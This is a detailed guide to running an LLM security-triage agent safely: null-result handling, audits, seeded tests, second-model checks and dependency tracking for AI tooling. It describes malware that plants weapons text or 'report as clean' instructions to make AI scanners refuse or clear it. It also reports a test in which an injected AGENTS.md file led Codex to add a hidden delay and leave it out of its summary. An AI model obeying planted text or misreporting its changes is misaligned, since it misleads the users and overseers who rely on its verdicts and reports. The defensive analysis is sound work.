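So far the agent may answer "harmless", "suspicious" or "severe". The company should add "uncertain", so that a model with too little evidence doesn't have to guess. The software around the model must also handle three outcomes that are not verdicts: a refusal, where the model or a guardrail declines the task; a timeout, where no answer arrives within the time allowed; and a malformed answer, which doesn't fit the required format.

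| Outcome | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| Harmless (benign) | Close the alert if the verdict passes the format and evidence checks, otherwise queue it for an analyst |
| Suspicious or severe (malicious) | Queue it, and for severe verdicts request isolation within the caps |
| Uncertain | Collect the missing context once and ask again, then queue it |
| Refusal | Mark it as unexamined, run conventional checks and queue it |
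| Timeout | Retry once, then queue it |
| Malformed answer | Retry once, then queue it, without guessing what the model meant |

Refusals, timeouts and malformed answers are null results, which don't show whether the alert is an attack. The safest design lets the software close an alert only after a valid "harmless" verdict and sends everything else to the queue, including outcomes that no engineer foresaw. This design fails closed, which here means that the alert stays open when the AI system doesn't return a valid verdict.

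A retry makes sense after a timeout, since providers have brief faults, but it is riskier after a refusal. If the same model answers "harmless" on the second attempt, the software should still queue the alert, because something in the input triggered the refusal and nobody has found out what. Reviewing these alerts takes analysts some time. At a rate of 1%, null results would add 100 alerts a month to the queue.

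### The malware that made scanners refuse

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads through public software packages. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample that researchers at the software company JFrog found in an infected npm package. Most of the sample's techniques were familiar. The package kept the genuine library code as cover. Installing it started a file containing a large block of disguised code, which unpacked and ran itself. If anything went wrong, the installation still finished normally, so the developer would notice nothing.

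Unusually, the file opened with plain English text before the code, resembling a request involving classified documents about weapons. The text was meant to trigger a guardrail so that the scanner would give no verdict, rather than a clean one.

JFrog submitted the same file to several models through chat pages, APIs and the coding agent Claude Code, and to a model running on a local machine.

| Model | Access route | Result |
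|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every route tested | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | API | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | Chat page | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Every route tested | Found the planted text and the disguised code |
| Qwen | Local machine | Found the planted text and the disguised code |

Cohen watched some of the blocked models' answers as they formed and saw them begin to list the disguised code and even the planted text. Then the guardrail deleted the unfinished analysis and replaced it with a refusal. The models had not mistaken the file for a safe one, but a pipeline that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would have let the package through.

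The two Gemini results matter to anyone who buys or builds a scanner, because a team that tried the file on the chat page and then connected its pipeline to the API would have tested a different system from the one it deployed. The results come from testing one file against the guardrails in place in June 2026, and Cohen expects them to change as providers adjust their filters. JFrog tested general-purpose models, so the results don't show how many commercial scanners would have passed the package.

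Other attackers were using the same trick that month. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found text about biological and nuclear weapons at the start of malicious code in Python packages from a related campaign called Hades. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) describes how the same campaign planted an instruction for models to report the code as clean. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a user whose Claude Fable chat stopped after the user gave it the file, but calls this check unscientific.

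By the end of August, the method had appeared in espionage. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment requesting help with a nuclear weapon. ESET, the security company that found the script, named the technique GuardBreaker. It infers from the comment that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but does not report that the technique stopped any scanner. ESET also describes an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill a model's input before the malicious part. The model would then answer without having read the whole file, which is a different kind of null result.

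Refusals also happen when no attacker is trying to cause them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates on legitimate defensive work of 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. Offensive keywords predicted which requests models would refuse barely better than chance, so deleting a list of trigger words before the model reads a file would probably not solve the problem. The zero rate for log analysis is encouraging for a triage agent, but an intruder who can write to a log can also add text that triggers a guardrail.

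Cohen, ESET and Zscaler ThreatLabz all conclude that when an AI system refuses to analyze a file, the file must go to another check and never be cleared because of the refusal. That check can be a simple conventional rule, which guardrails don't affect. In the JFrog case, such a rule could have flagged a package that claimed to contain only type definitions, which developers' tools read but never run, yet started a program during installation.

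### How often AI triage misses attacks

Published miss rates for LLM triage range from zero to 70%. Some of the lowest come from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested models on alerts from two collections of network traffic. In the larger test, with 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, GPT-5 missed two attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none. In the smaller test, GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate but missed one of only five attacks. Its high accuracy mostly reflects the 30 false alarms it recognised, and one miss in five is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%.

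That benchmark pairs each alert with a recording of the relevant traffic, but a triage agent usually has to find the evidence itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and drew 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could search the SIEM before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert.

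The researchers organised the model's work in five common ways. The simplest was a single pass with up to three searches. Others let the model search repeatedly, take a majority vote over three investigations, or review its own answer. The single pass did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst method, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its verdict, missed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert.

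*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* examined triage by AI models in a simulated company based on Google's published infrastructure. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But a light Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, and the stronger Gemini 4 did so for 12.

The results improved when conventional code limited which alerts the model could close. In a redesigned pipeline, alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, this protected 102 of the 127 detected attacks from any mistake by the model, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It lost four attacks over three new periods, which was still far fewer than without the limits.

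| Study | Evidence the model had | Model | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | A recording of the relevant traffic | GPT-5 | 2 of 50, and 1 of 5 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | A recording of the relevant traffic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50, and 1 of 5 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Whatever it found in the SIEM | GPT-4.1 | 91 to 158 of 225 |
| *Dynamic Reasoning*, no limits on closing | Up to 25 selected events and some context | Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 |

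At the invented company, a miss rate of 4% would mean two missed attacks a month, and 40% would mean 20. The studies used different models and counted attacks differently, so the company can't use any of them to work out where its agent falls within that range. The study by Tsegai and colleagues is also a poor guide to attacks that use stolen passwords, because 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server.

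Vendors may instead quote the share of closed alerts that were truly harmless. This number is nearly useless to the company because 9,950 of its 10,000 alerts are harmless, so an agent that closed alerts at random would score about 99.5%.

### Format and evidence checks

The company therefore has to measure its own agent's performance. To see what each available method would reveal, suppose the agent misses five of the month's 50 attacks.

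Before the software acts on any verdict, conventional code checks its format and evidence. The code confirms that the answer is one of the four permitted words, that it refers to the right alert, and that every log entry it cites exists and was in the text the model received. These checks catch broken answers and invented evidence, but they would not necessarily catch any of the five misses. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, no answer cited an event that was missing from the evidence. The models closed so many attacks because they drew the wrong conclusions from real events.

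A more useful check is to look at how much evidence the model found. Tsegai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 tended to treat an empty search as a reason to close an alert. With one of the methods, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches had returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one had. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that returned no records.

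A rule in code can easily keep such alerts from being closed, but it would also hold back many harmless ones. In the same study, 18% of the investigations of harmless alerts closed the alert correctly but without any records. At the company, analysts would get roughly 1,800 extra alerts a month. It would be better for the software to run a wider search first, such as for all activity on the same computer that hour, and to queue the alert only if the model still has nothing to base its verdict on.

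The model's stated confidence is a weaker safeguard. *Dynamic Reasoning* included small models whose training examples all gave a confidence of 0.9, and which then stated 0.9 for every answer. A rule that allowed closure at 0.9 or above had no effect on them. Before the company bases a rule on its agent's confidence values, it should check how they are distributed and whether they are lower for wrong verdicts.

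Summaries and recommendations need checks of their own, especially since text planted in the logs can corrupt a summary without producing a false verdict. Code can compare every computer name, address and time in a summary with the original log entries, and reject a recommendation whose target does not appear in the alert. Omissions are much harder to detect automatically, so an analyst could check a few summaries each week by listing the important events from the logs before reading the summary, then comparing the two.

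### Random audits of closed alerts

In a random audit, analysts take a random sample of the alerts the agent closed and investigate them from scratch. It is the only one of these methods that checks for real attacks among those alerts, including kinds of attack that nobody thought to test.

Sampling can easily overlook missed attacks because they are rare among so many closed alerts. Suppose the analysts review 300 of the 9,000 closed alerts and find no mistakes. If 1% of the closed alerts had been attacks, the sample would have had only about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 9,000 is 90 alerts, and there were only 50 attacks that month, so the agent could have missed all of them and the audit could still have found no mistakes.

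If the agent missed five, a sample of 300 has about a 16% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance requires about 4,050 reviews, because the probability that a sample of *n* includes none of the five is about (1 − *n*/9,000)⁵, which falls to 0.05 at that size. At two minutes each, those reviews would take 135 hours a month, and a proper investigation takes longer than two minutes.

Small audits are more useful when the company repeats them regularly. If the agent misses five attacks every month and analysts review 300 closures every month, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one missed attack within a year. Regular audits can therefore expose a lasting weakness, though perhaps many months after an intruder first benefited from it.

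It is also sensible for the company to review more closures where a mistake would do serious harm, such as alerts about administrators' computers. However, the 1% bound applies only to a sample drawn at random from all closures. If the analysts choose half of the 300 for their importance, the 150 drawn at random support a bound of only about 2%.

### Hiding the verdict from the auditor

An audit also depends on the analyst disagreeing with the agent when the agent is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as following wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the tool did not flag.

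Microsoft's randomised trial of its phishing triage agent, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), gives the most direct evidence for security work. The trial assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspicious emails first. The third received the emails in the same order but did not know an agent had sorted them. Pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

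The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by changing verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without AI. False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. 54% of analysts accepted them, while 48% of the group without AI made the same mistake.

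The verdicts also helped. Analysts who saw a correct "not malicious" verdict agreed with it 86% of the time, while the group without AI recognised 65% of the same emails as harmless. Bono calculates that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only the ones the agent had flagged, or about three times as many if the agent made more mistakes and malicious emails were more common.

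This is a vendor's study of its own product, and it used phishing emails rather than SIEM alerts. The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because the falsely cleared email always came after the first five in the group with verdicts, while the group without AI saw the emails in random order.

Wider research on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work for performance pay, yet the effect was still large. More evidence from SOCs would help, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there are few empirical studies of how trust signals affect analysts'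 decisions.

Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit, because they will mostly agree with it. That is a fair argument against having people reread every cleared email with the verdict beside it, but a weaker one against an audit, where the company can hide the verdict. If auditors at the invented company missed 46% of the attacks in their sample, their chance of finding at least one of the five with 300 reviews would fall from 16% to 9%. If they missed 17%, it would fall to 13%.

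The simplest way to hide the agent's verdict is to mix ten closed alerts a day, unmarked, into the analysts' normal queue. If an analyst needs the agent's reasons, the screen can show them after the analyst enters a decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the company places a known attack sample among the agent's normal inputs to see whether the agent catches it. Because the company knows the right answer in advance, it doesn't have to search thousands of closed alerts for a mistake.

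The invented company could plant 60 samples a month, or two a day. If the agent catches all 60, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%, because an agent that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent misses 10% of attacks, as in the example of five in 50, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 60 samples will expose the problem. A monthly audit with five times as many reviews had a 16% chance of exposing it. If the agent misses a single sample, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 8%, and the engineers have a case they can study in full.

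This result applies only to the kind of attack sampled. If the 60 samples consist of 12 from each of five kinds of attack, catching them all gives a bound of about 22% for each of those kinds and no bound for a sixth.

Triage is likely to be weakest against new kinds of attack. The complete pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning* detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its author had in mind when tuning the rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of types written later. Much of that drop occurred before the LLM stage, but the LLM stage can have the same weakness. A small model trained for triage wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar attacks and 36% of alerts from unfamiliar ones. A company that keeps reusing last year's test samples won't measure how well its triage handles newer attacks.

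At least some samples should come from techniques reported in recent weeks, and from people who did not write the detection rules or the agent's prompt. Some should contain planted text that has been revised over several attempts. *Dynamic Reasoning* used a second model to write cover stories for attacks that the light Gemini model had flagged. The first attempt got 22% of these attacks closed, and allowing up to eight attempts raised that to 56%.

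Samples also have to be unrecognisable, because a model may react to an incidental feature they share. *Dynamic Reasoning* describes a malware classifier that read raw files and seemed almost perfect, flagging only 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools. It then flagged 29.9% of harmless programs built with a tool absent from its training, because it had partly learned to recognise which tools had built a file. Similarly, if all the company's samples came from the same test account or used the same attack program, the agent might catch them for that reason alone.

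The test should use ordinary computers, user names and working hours, and the list of samples should be stored where neither the agent nor most analysts can read it. Notes on past alerts are also likely to reveal tests. If an analyst writes "this was a test" in the knowledge base, the agent may find the note when a similar alert appears and close the new alert, even if it is real. Nobody should give the agent a rule for ignoring tests, because an intruder could imitate a test.

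Realistic samples can trigger a real response, so before the test starts, one person outside the on-call team should know which alerts are samples and be able to cancel any isolation request. The software can withdraw most caught samples before they reach the analysts, leaving a few in the queue to test whether the analysts catch them too. A caught sample also confirms that the agent is still running.

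### Tracking rates over time

The software can easily count how many alerts the agent closed, escalated or failed to judge each day. A control chart plots these daily counts with limits that show how far they normally vary by chance, so that people investigate only unusual days.

The company's agent handles about 333 alerts a day and closes 90% of them. If alerts are independent, the standard deviation of the daily closure rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 333), or about 1.6 percentage points. Control charts usually place limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, which here gives about 85% and 95%. The rate would fall outside these limits by chance about once a year. Real alerts arrive in bursts and differ at weekends, so the company should compare the limits with several months of its own data and widen them if necessary.

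The chart would reveal a faulty prompt change that made the agent close nearly everything, but not the five missed attacks. Even if all five fell on one day, they would change that day's rate by only 1.5 points, and crossing the limit would take about 17 extra closures.

Separate charts for each detection rule are more sensitive. Suppose the rule covering office programs that start command-line programs raises 20 alerts a month, and the agent normally closes half of them. If somebody adds the false sentence about the accounts department's reporting tool to the agent's instructions, the agent may close all 20, which has about a one in a million probability of happening by chance. But if the agent normally closes 90% of a rule's alerts, it would close all 20 in about one month out of eight anyway, so the chart would show nothing unusual.

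Null results should have their own chart because they are normally rare. If the agent refuses one alert in a typical week and then refuses six in one night, somebody should read those six immediately, because they may all contain the same planted text.

### When a second model helps

A second model can check all 9,000 closures, which people can't. Whether this improves the closures depends on what information the second model is given and what happens when its conclusion differs from the first model's.

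Asking the same model to reconsider is a poor way to check its conclusions. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, one self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The other corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. In most of the first method's changes, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among separate roles. One LLM gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another checks for contradictions and gaps without access to the first one's reasoning. A third, the judge, decides or requests more evidence. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack, while closing it requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete search. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and cost about 11 cents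 per alert with GPT-4.1, or roughly $1,100 a month at the invented company's volume.

The reduction in misses seems to come mainly from how the first LLM collected and weighed evidence, while the additional models mostly saved analysts' time. The judge overruled the first LLM 31 times, each time correctly removing a false alarm, and never caught an attack that the first LLM would have closed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first LLM alone caught 92.6% of them, the same share as the full system, with less than a fifth of the text.

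The choice of model mattered more than the number of roles. With the same AIDA design, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's results on the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

Using more than one method can catch attacks that a single method misses, if any one method can escalate an alert. The five original methods made partly different mistakes, so this rule would have escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, compared with 60% for the best method alone. But it would also have escalated 14% of the harmless alerts. At the company, that would send the analysts about 1,400 false alarms a month, compared with at least 950 now.

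For the triage agent, the second model should come from another provider and assess the evidence before it receives the first model's verdict. A model with different guardrails may also read a file that the first refuses, as several models did in JFrog's test. The second model should be able to reopen an alert that the first closed, but never close one that the first escalated. The same false statement in a log may still mislead both models, so the second model's agreement is not independent proof.

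The company can test the arrangement on its seeded samples and a set of harmless alerts, counting how many wrong verdicts the second model corrects and how many correct ones it changes to wrong. If the second model only removes false alarms, it may still be worth the money, but the company should not count it as protection against missed attacks.

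## Tracking what the AI system depends on

Audits and seeded tests measure how well the triage agent judges alerts, but the results hold only for the model, prompt and software that the invented company tested. Other organisations make most of those components and keep releasing new versions. During 2026, attackers published malware disguised as ordinary updates to an AI gateway, an agent toolkit and a coding assistant's extension. To tell quickly whether such a release affects it, the company must already know which components and versions the agent depends on and which machines they are installed on.

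### What to list

A dependency here is anything whose replacement could change the agent's verdicts or expose its credentials. This includes software outside the agent's server, such as an engineer's text editor. The editor never handles alerts, but malware in it could use the engineer's login to change the detection settings.

For each dependency, the company needs a name precise enough to search for, a way to pin the version and an alert when it changes. Pinning a component means fixing it to one exact version, so that it changes only on purpose. A version name alone is a weak pin because whoever controls the source can sometimes reuse the name for different contents. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file, is safer because any change to the file produces a different string.

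| Layer | How to identify it | How to fix the version | How to notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider and full dated version name | Request that version, never "latest" | Log the version name returned with each answer, and rerun a fixed set of alerts daily |
| Prompts and instruction files | Repository, file and commit | Deploy from one approved commit and make the files read-only | Compare the hash of the running file with the approved one |
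| Model files, such as a local classifier | Source, file name and hash | Keep a copy in the company's own store | Refuse to load a file whose hash differs |
| Libraries | Package name and version, including packages that other packages bring in | A lock file that lists every version and hash | Stop the build on any mismatch |
| AI gateway | Hash of the installed image | Deploy by hash instead of by tag | Compare the running image with the record |
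| Tool connectors | Program version and the list of functions it offers the model | Pin local programs | Save the function list daily and compare |
| Editor extensions | Name, version, marketplace and installation date | Turn off automatic updates and allow only approved versions | Search all engineers' machines weekly |
| Data feeds | Supplier, address and format | Keep daily copies to return to | Alert on sudden changes in size or content |
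| Build tools and scanners | Name, version, hash and the secrets they can read | Pin by hash | Review every change to the build configuration |

The company can only partly pin a hosted model. Using a dated model name should keep the provider from substituting a different model, but the guardrails around it can still change. In JFrog's malware test, Gemini gave different results through the chat page and the API, which shows how much guardrails can matter. A data feed has to keep updating, because last month's list of hostile addresses is of little use. The company therefore has to monitor both for changes.

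Instruction files are easy to overlook because they contain ordinary text. Many agents read a file of project instructions, often called AGENTS.md, and trust it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which researchers wrote a malicious library that replaced this file when the library ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, Codex instead followed the new file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of the summary for reviewers.

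A compromised library can alter an AI system's instruction file. OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library. It has a point, since such a library can already run its own code. But removing the library doesn't restore the instruction file, and a malware scanner may not flag a few English sentences. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact library versions and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

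Attackers have since used the same kinds of file. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its code repositories after attackers planted malware that stole credentials when people opened the code in AI coding tools. StepSecurity found a planted rule file that presented the malware to an editor's AI agent as a required setup step. Another file made the editor run the malware without an AI agent as soon as a developer opened the folder. The company's record should therefore include editor settings as well as instructions for agents.

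### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers reached the AI gateway LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by the company Aqua. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its build pipeline.

Trivy had already been attacked once that year. According to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers stole a token, took over Trivy's GitHub repository and used it to publish two tampered versions of Trivy's editor extension on 27 and 28 February. These versions hijacked AI coding tools on developers' machines. VPN Central is a minor outlet, and its account doesn't establish who attacked Trivy in March.

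A second compromise was public by 23 March. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, quotes a warning, sent to a security mailing list that day, that the attack was still going on and that Trivy's compromise seemed to be growing. The malicious LiteLLM packages appeared the next morning. A team that listed scanners among its dependencies could have switched Trivy off when it read the warning, though the attackers may have had LiteLLM's credentials by then.

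In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's CEO and CTO, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why a bad scanner led to a bad release.

- Nobody had pinned Trivy, so a compromised version could enter the pipeline without anyone at LiteLLM approving it.
- Tests, scans and publishing all shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed.
- Those secrets were long-lived credentials for PyPI and the Docker registries.

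The attackers apparently bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code to do this. Both versions contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM.

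LiteLLM reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Customers who ran the official Docker image were unaffected because the image pins its components and did not use the malicious packages. Others could have received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM if another package they used, such as an agent framework, required LiteLLM without specifying a version.

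Forty minutes is the shortest of several possible windows. LiteLLM treats anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a span of more than five hours, as possibly affected. By 16:00, it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages completely. LiteLLM also published scripts that search an organisation's build logs for the two versions, with a default window of 08:00 to 12:44. An organisation checking its records should search the whole day, because searching a few more hours of logs takes little extra work and an internal copy of a package can remain in use after PyPI has removed the original.

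Automatic warnings were slower than the attack. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) is an entry in a public database that security tools use to recognise malicious packages. It is dated 11:15 UTC, but the database first imported a report on the package at 22:11, about eleven and a half hours after the first upload. A tool that relied only on this entry could have given no warning all day.

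LiteLLM has since separated its tests, scans and publishing, and begun pinning its build tools. It also planned to wait before adopting new versions of the packages it uses. Separating these steps would have helped even with the scanner, Trivy, unpinned, because a compromised version would have had no publishing credentials to steal.

### Two later cases

On 29 October 2026, a modified copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared on the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic did not make the malicious version and that at most 5,000 users were affected. On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of the official Python package for the Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents.

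| | Agent Framework | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Time available | About 31 minutes, then about 8 | About 11 hours |
| Possible reach | Roughly 150 to 190 downloads | At most 5,000 users |
| What started the code | Starting Python | Loading the extension |
| What it attempted | Stealing stored credentials and requesting new ones | Collecting details of the machine and installing a backdoor |

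The download figure for Agent Framework is a rough estimate. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) bases its figure of about 150 on the package's average of 287 downloads an hour. At that rate, the first version would have had 148 downloads in its 31 minutes, and including the second version's eight minutes raises the total to about 187.

The attack continued after PyPI quarantined the first version. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* puts the two uploads within 33 minutes of each other, so the second came about two minutes after the quarantine. The attackers evidently still had permission to publish. Anyone who read the first warning and installed the newest version could have installed the malware in the second upload. It was safer to return to 1.26.0, the last clean version, and stay there.

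The malware was also hard to notice in use. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that both releases still depended on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked normally. Meanwhile, the malicious code read the settings of up to 300 other running programs and tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services. Replacing the stored passwords would not cancel tokens it had already obtained. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments completely and replace every credential within reach, and that at the end of November the company still couldn't say when it would reopen the toolkit's code repository.

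The Cursor case shows that a record needs more than an extension's name. Menow's *Claude Code* points out that the malicious extension has the same name as the genuine one, so the name does not identify an affected installation. An investigator also needs the version, the marketplace it came from and the date it was installed or updated. The version now installed may not help, because a clean update could have replaced the malicious one.

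Details can also change after the first warning. Phorion, whose researchers analysed the extension, published a report on 30 October and revised it the next day to correct the marketplace's name and add version 2.1.312. A company that had searched only for 2.1.313 would have needed to search again.

Errors in the malware limited the damage. Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) cites Cursor's explanation that a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the malware still added the attacker's login key, sent out details of the machine and installed programs to restart it. Uninstalling the extension could leave those programs behind.

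### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It normally gives each component's name, version, supplier and hash, and shows which components depend on which others. If a warning identifies a package in the same standard format as the SBOM, software can check one against the other. For example, the OSV entry for LiteLLM contains a standard package identifier and the exact two versions affected, so searching a complete SBOM for them takes seconds.

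An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) extends the list to models and data. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, can both record this information. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and lets the maker attach a model card describing its architecture, training datasets, test results, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI and for datasets, including how the maker trained the model, where the data came from, how large the dataset is and any known biases. SPDX can also record which datasets a model was trained on.

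An AI-BOM contains only the information that someone enters. The provider of a hosted model may not disclose the training data, and a customer who never receives the model file can't calculate its hash. The AI-BOM for such a model may list only a provider, a version name and a link to public documentation. Even a complete entry does not show whether the model resists planted text or how many attacks it misses.

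An SBOM can also leave out the tool that causes the problem. Trivy ran while LiteLLM was being built but was not part of the gateway that customers installed, so an ordinary list of the gateway's components would not have included it. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 can describe the build process too, but someone has to choose to add that information. The company's own prompts, permissions and editor extensions usually need separate entries.

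Buyers shouldn't expect the law to fill these gaps. The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to draw up an SBOM, but it only has to cover a product's top-level dependencies, and makers don't have to publish it. LiteLLM is often a dependency of another package, so the SBOM may omit it. The invented company should ask vendors for the full list in its contracts, and ask how soon they will report a malicious component on it.

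An SBOM describes one version of the software, so one generated once a year for an audit will be wrong within weeks. The build pipeline should create a new SBOM for every release, and the company should keep the old ones because an investigator may need to know what was running at a particular time.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one the company approved, but not that the approved file was safe. If an engineer had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.8 by hash during its 40 minutes on PyPI, the malicious file would have passed the check at every later installation for as long as the company's mirror supplied it.

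A signature links a file to whoever holds a particular key or controls a particular build process, which helps when an attacker steals only the publishing password. The attackers in March uploaded their packages directly to PyPI and could not have produced a valid signature from LiteLLM's pipeline without taking over the pipeline too. Dholakia and Jaff introduced signing after the attack for this reason. But the malicious release of October 2026 came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, so a signature would only have confirmed its origin.

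The check also depends on where the customer gets the key. LiteLLM offers its public key at two addresses, one using a release tag and the other using the hash of a fixed point in the code's history. It recommends the hash, because the tag is reliable only while the rules protecting tags are in force. An attacker who could move the tag could replace the key and sign malware with the new one.

After the March attack, LiteLLM also compared its recent releases with the source code they were supposed to come from. This can reveal code added during building or publishing, which a signature check would miss, but it can't detect malicious changes to the source code itself. The company can't do this for hundreds of libraries, but it may be worth doing for the few that handle provider keys or pass verdicts between the LLM and the rest of the system.

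A dependency may still be malicious after passing all these checks, so it matters what its code can reach. Paulsen, a technology executive at the software company Coder, told Help Net Security that teams should install packages from an internal mirror of approved versions, delete each build environment after use and block unapproved outgoing connections. In the March, October and November attacks, the stolen credentials all had to leave the victim's network, and blocking connections to unknown destinations might have prevented that.

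### How long to wait before updating

If the company installs every update immediately, it will sometimes install malware that no one has noticed yet, but waiting a week leaves known flaws unpatched for that time. LiteLLM had both a malicious update and a known flaw within five weeks of each other.

In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a SQL injection flaw in its gateway's key check that let outsiders query the gateway's database without logging in. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes what happened next, using traffic recorded by the security company Sysdig.

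LiteLLM published its warning on 20 April at 21:14 UTC. The warning reached GitHub's global database, which many security tools check, on 24 April at 16:17. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came on 26 April at 04:24. The often-quoted gap of 36 hours is counted from the database entry, and the gap from LiteLLM's own warning was five days and seven hours.

The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that hold the gateway's keys, the providers' credentials and the server's settings. Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a key. Sysdig could have missed earlier attempts against other gateways.

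The following table compares four waiting periods. The last column applies if the company starts counting when the warning enters the global database and installs the fix as soon as the period ends.

| Wait | LiteLLM malware, March | Cursor extension, October | LiteLLM database flaw, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exposed for at least 40 minutes | Exposed for 11 hours | Fixed 36 hours before the first known attempt |
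| 12 hours | Avoided | Avoided by less than an hour | Fixed 24 hours before |
| 24 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Fixed 12 hours before |
| 7 days | Avoided | Avoided | Still open for 5½ days after |

Based on these cases, a 24-hour wait looks like the best single rule. It would also have avoided both Agent Framework releases and the October release of LiteLLM. But in every case somebody found the malware within hours, and a short wait does not protect against malware that stays available for months, as the npm package aimed at AI scanners did.

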